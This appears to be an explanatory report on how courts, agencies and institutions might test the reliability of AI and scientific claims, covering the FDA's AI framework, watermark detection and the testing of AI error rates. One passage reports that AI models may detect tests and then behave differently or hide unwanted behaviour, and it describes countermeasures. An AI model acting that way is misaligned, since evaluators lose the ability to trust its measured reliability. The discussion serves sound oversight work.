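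The dispute went back to a 1993 Harvard study of air pollution that followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the researchers found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set costly limits on fine particles in 1997. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and did not publish the raw data, and critics called the study "secret science".

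Supporters of the rule argued that people who have to pay for a regulation should be able to check the evidence for it. Cybercheck illustrates their concern. Open data also let other researchers test whether a result depends on one questionable choice in the analysis.

Opponents replied that the rule would push aside some of the best evidence. Medical records can identify a person even without a name, and researchers cannot always go back to participants from decades ago to ask permission. They also cannot expose people to a pollutant again to produce a newer study with open data. Openness makes a study easier to check but does not make it accurate, so a small, careless study with public data could have counted for more than a large, careful one with private data.

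Private data could already be checked. In the late 1990s the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, gave an independent team access to the Harvard data. The team largely confirmed the original result. The public had to trust that team, but the confirmation is more convincing because carmakers had an interest in finding a mistake.

The rule lasted less than a month. The EPA had treated it as an internal matter and put it into effect immediately, but on January 27 a federal judge in Montana ruled that it was too substantial to be handled that way. He struck it down on February 1 at the new Biden administration's request, and no court ever decided whether an agency should prefer studies with open data.

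### "Restoring Gold Standard Science"

President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that does not need approval from Congress. Federal Register's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025) contains the text. It defines gold standard science as science that is:

- reproducible and transparent;
- open about error and uncertainty, and skeptical of its own findings;
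- designed so that evidence could prove a hypothesis false;
- subject to unbiased peer review and free of conflicts of interest;
- collaborative across disciplines, and willing to treat negative results as useful.

Several of these criteria resemble the Daubert factors. The order omits general acceptance, perhaps because its drafters thought that the accepted view was sometimes the problem. Collaboration is a good habit for researchers, but it is weak evidence that a particular result is right.

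The order also requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code, as far as the law and practical limits allow. Many courts required less disclosure for DNA software. But agencies do not have to disclose the risk models they use to choose whom to investigate or punish, even though the people chosen might have the strongest reason to want those models checked.

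Each agency head appoints a senior official to handle alleged violations of the order. This official must be a political appointee or a senior manager from outside the career civil service. The official can use Information Quality Act procedures to have scientific information corrected, and can refer employees for discipline. Unless other laws provide another way, this is the only way to enforce the order, and the order gives nobody a right to sue. An agency can ask the White House to waive any of the requirements.

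The order's main weakness is its choice of gatekeeper. A judge in a Daubert hearing usually doesn't care which side wins, but a political appointee works for an administration that often does. The order allows this official to consult scientists when setting up the process but doesn't require it, nor does it require scientists to take part in deciding a case. An official who wanted to reject an inconvenient study could nearly always find a criterion it failed, because few studies meet all nine.

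The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, welcomed the order. Its senior fellow Marlo Lewis called it "a sea-change in national policy" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. The reproducibility crisis is real, since researchers in psychology and cancer biology have often failed to repeat published results. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies, called the order's goal "noble, albeit confusing" and disputed its account of falling trust in scientists. Trust was lower than before the pandemic but had recently begun to recover.

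One of the order's examples suggests that existing law can correct bad agency science. The National Marine Fisheries Service had restricted lobster fishing based on a worst-case forecast for North Atlantic right whales that the agency thought was very likely wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's opinion in 2023. The law on endangered species already required the agency to use the best available data, and the judges held that this did not mean the most pessimistic forecast, so they did not need Daubert.

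The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies began publishing plans to carry it out that summer, but the plans do not show whether appointees will treat studies they like and studies they dislike the same way. The administration's own use of science has given critics reason to doubt that they will. The day before Trump signed the order, the administration released a report on children's health that cited at least seven studies that did not exist, according to the news site NOTUS. Other reporters found traces of ChatGPT in its references. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. Reporters found the mistakes by looking up the references, which any official could have done before publication.

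In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five scientists who doubted that climate change was as dangerous as most researchers believe. The EPA cited it when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. More than 85 scientists wrote a long rebuttal of the report. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the 1972 law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views. Outsiders could enforce that law in court, but not the executive order's requirement of unbiased peer review.

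### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's approach to AI starts with the decision someone has to make. Drug companies use AI to choose patients for trials, predict the effects of a dose, and look for side effects after a drug goes on sale. RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* reports that the agency's drug center has received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends seven steps for showing that a model's output is credible. The agency adapted the first few steps from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices.

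The first step is to state the question. In the FDA's main example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant had to spend 24 hours in the hospital after taking it. The company wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question is which participants do not need to stay.

In the second step, the company defines the context of use, which is the exact job the model will do and what other evidence people will consider. Here the model would predict each participant's risk from lab results and other information, and its prediction alone would decide who went home. The context of use plays the same role as "fit" in Daubert. A model may be good enough to decide which hospital patients a nurse should check first but not to decide who leaves.

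The third step is to rate the risk, which has two parts that the company rates separately. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely the harm is. In this example, model influence is high because nothing else would catch a mistake, and decision consequence is high because a participant could die at home, so the risk is high.

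The fourth step is a plan for testing the model. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for details of its design, training data and known limitations. The company has to test the model on data that it did not use to develop it, perhaps from a different trial, and report confidence bounds with the results. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together, because a doctor who usually accepts the model's advice will not catch many of its mistakes.

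The remaining steps are to carry out the plan, write a report that includes any departures from it, and decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before they start testing.

### Working through a high-risk and a low-risk case

The FDA takes its examples only as far as the third step, but an invented example shows how the remaining steps might go. Suppose the company tests its model on an earlier trial in which 30 of 600 participants had the reaction, and the model rates all 30 as high-risk. Even with no misses in the test, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the model's miss rate is about 9.5 percent. At that rate, if 50 people in a new trial of 1,000 were going to have the reaction, the company might send about five of them home.

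The company would need about 300 reactions without a miss to bring the bound down to 1 percent, which would take a trial of 6,000 people at the same reaction rate. It would also have to show that using the model would let a useful number of people go home, since a model that rated everyone as high-risk would never miss a reaction.

If the FDA found this evidence inadequate, the company could collect more data or try a different model. It could add a safeguard, such as a wearable monitor for everyone who goes home. It could also reduce the model's influence by having a doctor examine each low-risk participant before discharge. If none of this was enough, the company would have to change or abandon the proposed use.

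The FDA's other example is a camera system that uses AI to check whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence of an error is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

The FDA's AI guidance gives no low-risk example. One might be a camera system that checks tablet coatings for uneven color, when the color does not affect the dose and workers also inspect a sample by eye.

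| Model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides who leaves the hospital | High | High | High |
| Checks the amount in each vial | Low | High | Medium |
| Checks the color of tablets | Low | Low | Low |

For the tablets, the company might need only a short description of the system and one modest test. If the system missed 5 percent of the badly colored tablets, some patients would get a discolored pill. Requiring 300 error-free trials, as for the model that sends patients home, would make little sense.

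The rating in the vial example is too low for rare faults. If a fault underfills one vial in 1,000 and workers measure 50 vials from the batch, they will find no underfilled vials about 95 percent of the time. The sample is a good check on a fault that affects the whole batch, but the AI is almost the only check on rare faults, so its influence there is high. A second source of evidence should lower the rating only for the mistakes it can catch.

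### What the FDA has not settled

The guidance is still a draft nearly two years after the FDA published it. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft in 2026. Even a final version would only recommend the seven steps, so companies could use another approach that satisfied the law.

The FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) summarizes some of them. BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, pointed out that a drug company often buys its AI from a vendor and cannot see how the vendor built it. It wanted a way for the FDA to get this information while protecting the vendor's secrets. The TrueAllele dispute was over the same problem, but here the FDA can refuse to accept the model's results until it is satisfied, which gives the drug company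 a reason to press the vendor.

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that the examples in the draft guidance concern direct risks to patients. An AI model that measures tumors on scans might not endanger anyone in a trial, but if it overestimated how much the tumors shrank, the FDA might approve a drug that does not work. The definition of decision consequence seems broad enough to cover this, though an example would have helped. Others asked how the framework applies to generative AI. The framework excludes AI that only helps a company work more efficiently, for instance by drafting its application, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. An invented citation in an AI-drafted application could affect a study's reliability.

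The agency has continued in the same direction. In January, the FDA (2026) and its European counterpart published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, including a clear context of use and testing in proportion to risk. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the drug center's plans for the year now include guidance on checking AI software in manufacturing and clinical research. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, criteria close to influence and consequence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, although businesses had often wanted uniform tests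 for the government's own science.

The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, but PharmaVoice reported in July that the policy on drug companies' use of AI had not changed. Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the agency, said in the article that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" for AI. A framework based on the decision rather than the technology should stay useful longer than most.

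### One bar or a bar that rises with the stakes

The executive order applies the same nine criteria to nearly all the science that agencies use, although its disclosure rules are stricter for influential information. With a single standard, people know in advance what they must show, and nobody can avoid it by calling a decision unimportant. Under the FDA's framework, by contrast, the company first assesses its own model's risk and saves money if the rating is low. The vial example shows that a rating can easily be too low even when the company has no bad intentions.

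A company can also validate a model for a minor task and later use it for a major one. Context of use is supposed to prevent this by requiring a new assessment for the new use, but this works only if somebody notices that the use has changed.

A worse problem with a single bar is that no one level suits every decision. A bar high enough for a model used to send trial participants home would make checking the color of tablets needlessly expensive, while one suited to the tablets would endanger the participants. Officials can grant exceptions, as the EPA's rule and the executive order both allow, but the result then still depends on their judgment, with less guidance than the FDA provides.

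The FDA also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data and wants approval, so it has a reason to produce good evidence quickly. Under a regulatory Daubert, the EPA would have to prove its case about a chemical, while the manufacturer, which may know the most about the chemical, would gain from every delay.

Requiring stronger evidence when the stakes are higher works well in the FDA's example because there is a safe alternative. If the model fails to meet the standard, everyone stays in the hospital for a night, which costs money but harms almost nobody. With a chemical that may be poisoning people, rejecting the evidence leaves them exposed. Higher stakes are then a reason to study the chemical more carefully, but also to act before the studies are finished. The FDA's definition of decision consequence covers the harm from a wrong answer, but its risk rating does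 not count the harm from doing without the model. A regulator who used the framework outside drug development would have to consider both.

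## Could an admissibility test govern public reliance on AI conclusions?

Under the FDA's framework, a drug company must satisfy a regulator before anyone relies on its AI model. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a supplement is safe, or reads an AI estimate in the news, has no regulator or judge to screen the answer. The court cases suggest what the public, or an institution acting for it, would need in place of that screening.

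| Method | Right answers known? | Errors measured in realistic conditions? | Who could inspect it? | Who had to justify it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint comparison | In tests | Partly; examiners knew it was a test | Both sides could see the prints | Prosecution, but judges rarely insisted | Courts admitted it for decades before anyone measured error rates |
| Firearm comparison | In tests | Partly, for the same reason | Both sides could see the marks | Prosecution | Maryland barred unqualified claims of a match |
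| DNA mixture software | Who was in the mixture, but not the right ratio | Partly; accuracy depends on the mixture | Developers, and some defense experts under restrictions | Prosecution | Most courts admitted it |
| Document review software | Yes, for sampled documents | Yes, on the lawsuit's own documents | Both sides in Da Silva Moore, one side in Schulte | The side using it, but its opponent in Schulte | Courts accepted it |
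| Horizon | Seldom | No | Fujitsu | Defendants, in effect | About 1,000 convictions |
| Cybercheck | Nobody collected them | No | Its maker | Prosecution, if anyone objected | Two murder convictions, then withdrawals |

Document review is the clearest success, because lawyers measured errors on the same documents they were searching and, in the early cases, the other side could check how they did it. Courts trusted fingerprint comparison for decades and were lucky that it turned out to be fairly accurate.

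In the Horizon and Cybercheck cases, the people who could have found the errors had no access to the records, or no records existed. The technology's sophistication mattered little, since Horizon mostly did addition and subtraction. Access also helps only if someone asks for it, and nobody asked for it in the first two Cybercheck trials.

### What a court has and the public lacks

A court has a gatekeeper, a proponent with a burden of proof, an opponent with a motive to object, a defined question and a deadline for deciding it. A person who asks a chatbot about a supplement has none of these. Nobody can stop the answer from reaching her, the chatbot's maker does not have to defend it, and no opponent sees the conversation. Her question may be too vague to test, and she can keep asking until she likes the answer.

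Excluding evidence works in court because jurors hear only what the judge admits. Members of the public who learn that an AI claim has failed a test have usually already read the claim, and may remember it better than the test result.

Institutions are better placed to apply such a test. A city council, a hospital or a newspaper can refuse to act on an AI claim until somebody has justified it, so it already has a gatekeeper and can impose a burden of proof. It usually lacks an opponent, because both the vendor and the staff who bought the AI system want it to work. To provide one, an institution could pay someone to look for faults, or give its data to people who already dislike the decision.

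An institution could not hold a hearing on every AI answer it receives, but it could hold one for each kind of task, such as summarizing patient records, and then check a random sample of the answers, as lawyers do with discarded documents. It can also reverse a decision more easily than a court can. Undoing the Horizon convictions took an act of Parliament, whereas a hospital could approve a system for a year and then test it again.

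### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", a kind of court for public disputes over science, which journalists later renamed the science court. Scientists on opposite sides of a policy dispute would question each other in front of a panel of scientists from outside the field. The panel would rule only on the facts, such as how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, and leave politicians to decide how many were acceptable.

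A White House task force backed the idea of a science court in 1976. Critics called it naive or authoritarian, and one compared it to Orwell's *1984* (Jurs, 2010, *Science Court*). Leaders of the main scientific societies still endorsed a trial run in January 1977. Within days, Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president. The new administration had other priorities, and the full-scale trial never took place.

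The sociologist Allan Mazur, who helped design the science court, ran part of a small one on whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines harm people. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements together. He asked the critics of the power lines for a list of factual claims and sent it to the other side, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The critics rewrote the list, and their opponents generally thought it much improved.

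Kantrowitz ran similar exercises on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defense system. In these trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had thought, and the existing data could not settle any of the remaining disagreements. Mazur concluded that the panel of judges was unnecessary, and that a referee who helped both sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about would be enough.

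Judges might have a larger role in a dispute about an AI system, because a panel could order a test of the system and then rule on the result. Testers can measure a program's error rate in days using a few hundred questions whose answers are known, whereas it can take decades of medical research to find out whether power lines cause disease.

Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be coaxed. A company whose AI product is selling well is in the winning side's position, so voluntary hearings would probably attract its critics but not the company. Daubert hearings avoid this problem because the court excludes evidence that its proponent doesn't justify. A public test would need similar leverage. Large customers such as hospitals have some, because they can refuse to buy software that the maker won't submit for testing.

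Jurs later proposed a federal court for the most complex scientific lawsuits. That would put more expertise on the bench, but it would help only people already in court.

### "Truthful AI"

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards for what AI systems say. Systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. The industry could set up these bodies, or governments could do so by law.

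The standard concerns whether a statement is true, regardless of whether the system believes it. One reason is that it is hard to say what an AI system believes. Another is that training might produce a system that believed a useful falsehood if developers rewarded it for the falsehood but penalized dishonesty.

The proposal would supply a gatekeeper, and anyone who challenged a statement would act as the opponent. But an adjudication body would have a harder job than a judge under Daubert, because it would have to decide whether a statement was likely to be false, not only whether there were good grounds for making it. That is easy for settled facts, but people need the most help with disputed claims. Certification is closer to Daubert because it examines how often a system is wrong and does not require an official answer to every question.

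Neither the science court nor the truthfulness standard directly addresses when an institution may act on an AI claim. The science court was meant for disputes between scientists, and Evans and colleagues were mainly concerned with what AI systems say, not with what people do in response. Rule 707 and the FDA's seven steps come closer, but Rule 707 would apply only in trials and the FDA's steps only to drugs.

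### Exclude the claim, label it or use it only as a lead

An institution that doubts an AI claim can refuse to consider it, as a judge can exclude expert testimony. It can also consider the claim together with a measured error rate, as PCAST recommended for fingerprints. Or it can use the claim as a reason to investigate but not as a ground for the final decision. Some police departments, for example, let officers use a face recognition match to choose whom to investigate but forbid arrests based on the match alone.

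Wisconsin's highest court adopted a weaker rule for COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) describes the 2016 case State v. Loomis, in which the court let judges consider the program's scores at sentencing but warned that a score could not be the only basis for a decision. A score can still decide a close case under this rule, which it could not do if judges used it only as a lead.

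Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent. An AI system flags 1,000 claims, including 400 of the fraudulent ones. If the agency stopped paying everyone the system flagged, 600 honest people would lose their benefits. If it refused to use the system, it would lose an easy way to find 400 fraudulent claims.

A label could help, but two accurate labels would give very different impressions. The system flags only 0.6 percent of honest claims, yet 60 percent of the claims it flags are honest. An official deciding about a flagged claim needs the 60 percent figure, though the vendor would probably advertise the 0.6 percent figure.

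Using the flags as leads looks best here, because investigators would examine only 1,000 files instead of 100,000. The result depends on how independently of the system they work. If they wrongly found fraud in 5 percent of the honest cases flagged, 30 innocent people would still lose their benefits, and the number would rise to 300 if they trusted the system so much that they found fraud in half of those cases. Police face the same problem when they use a face recognition program to pick a man for a photo lineup. The program matched him because he looks like the culprit, so a witness may well choose him for the same reason.

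A lead is therefore useful when there is an easy, independent way to check it. A label suits people who can act on a probability, such as a buyer deciding how much insurance to take out. Exclusion makes sense when there is no such check, nobody knows the error rate, and the institution can manage without the claim. As with the FDA's risk ratings, the evidence required should rise with the harm a mistake could do.

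### Would this be censorship?

A public body that decides which AI claims count as reliable could reject the ones its government dislikes. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda. They also warn that an official view of the truth could become hard to correct even if nobody abused it. They suggest that adjudicators should not follow precedent too closely and that AI systems should remain free to propose unconventional theories.

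A rule about reliance restricts much less than a rule about speech. When the judge excluded the Bendectin experts, they could still publish their views, and newspapers could still report them. Likewise, a council could decline to base its transport policy on an untested AI estimate while others remained free to publish it. The council's decision would mean only that nobody had shown the estimate to be reliable, not that it was false.

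This answer is weaker when the gatekeeper controls what people see. If a dominant search engine hid every AI claim that had failed a test, few people would see those claims, even though nobody had banned them. Labeling the claims is safer than hiding them, though a platform could still apply labels selectively.

The choice of gatekeeper also matters when the rule covers only reliance. The 2025 executive order on science gave enforcement to administration appointees, and doing the same for AI claims would invite the same suspicion. A gatekeeper could reduce the risk by publishing its questions and results after each test, so that outsiders could repeat the test with new questions, and by letting a rejected proponent return with better evidence. Several independent gatekeepers would be harder to capture than one, but they would sometimes disagree about the same system.

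### When the AI is better than its examiners

Measuring an error rate requires somebody to know the right answers, which becomes a problem when an AI system is better at the subject than the people who write the test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web and write programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Without web search, it got 46 right.

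One error in 50 is a rate of 2 percent, but with so few problems the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 11 percent. Each agent also attempted the set only once per condition, so a second run might have given a different score.

Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these mistakes, Astra's answer was right in every case.

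A simple calculation shows how much a faulty answer key can distort a score. Let *a* be the AI's error rate and *r* the error rate of the key. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers never coincide, they agree only when both are right, so they disagree in a share

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) = *a* + *r* − *ar*

of cases. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time and the key 10 percent, the AI will appear to be wrong 11.8 percent of the time. In about five out of six disagreements, the AI will be right.

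If the AI and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, the measured error rate can instead be too low. For example, both might copy a faulty formula from the same paper, and the graders would mark the AI's wrong answer correct. Some of the physicists had also used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Rechecking the answer key is necessary, but it can bias the result if graders recheck only the answers they first marked wrong, because those corrections can raise the AI's score but never lower it. PCAST refused to remove apparent clerical errors from the Miami-Dade fingerprint study for a similar reason. Chandra and colleagues mention such rechecking only for apparent errors. Their corrections are more convincing than the claims of clerical error in Miami-Dade, because the experts found specific mistakes in their own work and the answers were numbers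 that were hard to guess. Still, a fairer procedure would also have someone re-solve a random sample of the problems where the AI agreed with the key, without seeing either solution.

Testers can also start from the answer. They can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, or plant a known error in a set of accounts. They then know the answer even if they could not have found it themselves. The one problem that Astra missed when it had web access was of this kind. The agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of them did. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the problem's terms. Working backward from an answer can therefore produce a question that is unfair or has more than one good answer.

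The result also has limited fit. The problems required known techniques and had definite answers, and Chandra and colleagues think current agents are worse at choosing which problems are worth solving. A 2 percent error rate on physics calculations is weak evidence of how often the same agent would be wrong about a medical diagnosis or a transport policy.

AI models often detect signs that they are being tested, which makes any error rate from a special test less reliable. A model that detects a test may work more carefully or hide behavior its developers would not like. An institution could hide test questions among real ones, as PCAST suggested for fingerprint examiners, or check a random sample of the system's real answers afterward. The second method is safer because the questions are real, so there is no test to detect unless the model has information that its answers will be checked.

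### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody needed an error rate for the most famous AI result of 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, on November 20. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. In a formal proof, every step has been checked down to the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

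The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists what they checked. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

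Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes another check, which an outside mathematician ran on a university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independently written checker found no errors in the about 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems depend on. The scripts are public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work.

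Claude's record did not matter, because this proof would still be correct even if 99 of its previous 100 had been wrong. It also did not matter that the author was an AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis on the same day, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

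Formal checking still requires a reliable method, but the method is now the checker's rather than the author's. Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof, so it helped to use several checkers. Two of them have been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

A correct proof can also prove the wrong thing. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. The first is whether the statement in the code matches the theorem that people care about. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A careless translation into Lean that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

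This problem of fit occurs in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which had theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code covered the main theorem. Even when a proof is valid, checking the statement can take a lot of work. One company's proof of the theorem classifying the finite simple groups, which are basic objects in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

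Few public questions have answers that a computer can check in this way, but many AI claims contain parts that people can check directly, such as a sum or a quotation. An institution should check those parts before it asks about error rates.

### Watermarks and the Daubert factors

Schools, publishers and courts might rely on claims that an AI wrote a particular text, and researchers have already applied the Daubert factors to such claims. The evidence can be a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system puts into its writing. In one common method, called KGW, the system divides its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before choosing each word, and favors the green words. A detector then checks whether the text contains more green words than chance would explain.

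In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), Tamim and Khan tested the watermarking methods KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each method and used a program to make reworded versions with the same meaning. To measure false positives, they used human-written texts reworded in the same way.

| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
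|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts detected | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| False positives on human texts | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Detected texts that rewording hid, counted per attempt | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |

Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods satisfy the factors on testability and peer review but fail those on error rates and controlling standards. They also concluded that the methods partly satisfy general acceptance, because researchers accept them but forensic practitioners do not yet.

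Their verdict on error rates combines two questions. The methods are nearly useless to a teacher who wants to know whether the absence of a watermark shows that a student wrote an essay. KGW missed 70 percent of watermarked texts, so a negative result lowers the odds that a text has a watermark by only about 30 percent. Rewording the text makes a negative result even less informative.

A positive result from KGW, by contrast, is fairly strong evidence of a watermark. KGW detected 30 percent of watermarked texts and flagged none of 237 human ones. The 95 percent interval for its false positive rate extends to 1.6 percent, and even at that upper limit, a detection is about 19 times as likely for a watermarked text as for a human one. A cheat can remove the watermark, but that does not weaken the evidence against someone whose text still has one. With SynthID-Text the ratio is only about 4,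 far too low to accuse anyone. Other researchers have shown that watermarks can be forged, so even a correctly detected one might be a forgery.

The tests also used texts that were each only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and detectors should do better on longer texts because they have more words to count. Google's own version of SynthID may perform differently.

Tamim and Khan also built a scorecard with 12 criteria worth up to five points each. Unigram scored 40 out of 60, enough for a conditional pass, although it missed more watermarked texts than any other method tested. They recognize this as a limit of adding up points, since good documentation cannot make up for poor detection. A public test that simply counted Daubert factors would have the same weakness.

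### One claim from start to finish

In this invented example, a city opened a bus lane on Mill Road a year ago, and the council must decide whether to extend it to a second road. The transport department asks an AI system to analyze the records. The system concludes that the lane cut bus journey times by 2.5 minutes. The example shows how an admissibility test could work outside a courtroom.

The council first assigns the roles. The department is the proponent and must justify the claim. The city auditor, who does not report to the department, is the gatekeeper. Shopkeepers who lost parking spaces to the lane are natural opponents, so the council gives them the same data and pays for a statistician to help them.

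"Journey times" could include cars, but the data cover only buses. The auditor therefore narrows the question to whether the lane made the average rush-hour bus journey along Mill Road faster than it would have been without the lane.

Part of the answer is easy to check. The buses' location records show that the average journey time fell from 30 minutes to 26, and the statistician gets the same figures in a spreadsheet. Journey times on similar roads without a bus lane fell by 1.5 minutes over the same period. The system subtracted this from the 4-minute drop, which leaves 2.5 minutes.

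Whether the lane caused the difference is harder to check, because nobody can observe Mill Road without it. A consensus rule like Cheng's would not help, since no experts have studied this road. The auditor therefore tests the method on 200 other stretches of road where nothing changed. She gives each an imaginary bus lane with an opening date and asks the system what effect the lane had. The right answer is always zero. She then repeats the exercise after subtracting 2.5 minutes from every journey after the imaginary date, so the right answer is a reduction of 2.5 minutes.

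The requests look exactly like the real one and leave out the road names, so nothing obvious identifies them to the system as tests. At the physics study's price per problem, all 400 would cost at most about $1,200.

Where nothing had changed, the system reports a cut of at least 1.5 minutes on 6 of the 200 roads, a false positive rate of 3 percent with an upper 95 percent confidence bound of about 6 percent. Where the auditor had planted a cut of 2.5 minutes, it reports at least 1.5 minutes on 184 roads, or 92 percent. If half of all such schemes really cut journeys by about 2.5 minutes and the other half have no effect, the chance that a reported cut is real is

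0.92 / (0.92 + 0.03) ≈ 97%,

or about 94 percent if the false positive rate is at its upper bound. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because roads in the same city share weather and traffic, so the 200 tests are not fully independent. The auditor does not need to know how the system arrives at its estimates, because she has measured how often they are wrong.

The shopkeepers' statistician then finds that the city also removed two of the nine bus stops on Mill Road when the lane opened. The comparison roads and the 200 test roads kept all their stops, so the tests could not have revealed this problem. Buses on other routes spend about 30 seconds at each stop, which suggests that removing the two stops saved about a minute. The lane itself may have saved only about 1.5 minutes.

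The auditor excludes the claim as the system stated it. The method is reliable, but the conclusion goes further than the method can support in this case, and part (d) of Rule 702 is meant to exclude such conclusions. She admits a narrower claim, that the lane and the removal of two stops together cut rush-hour bus journeys by about 2.5 minutes. She publishes it with the error rates, a note that nobody measured the effect on cars, and the test data, so that a newspaper or a resident can check her work.

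The council must still decide how much weight to give the narrower claim. The second road has fewer buses, and the city does not plan to remove any of its stops, so the saving there could be smaller. If the extension needs only paint and signs, the council might reasonably try it for six months and measure the result. If it means rebuilding the road for $20 million, the council should first find out how much of the saving on Mill Road came from the lane, for example by putting the two stops back for a month.
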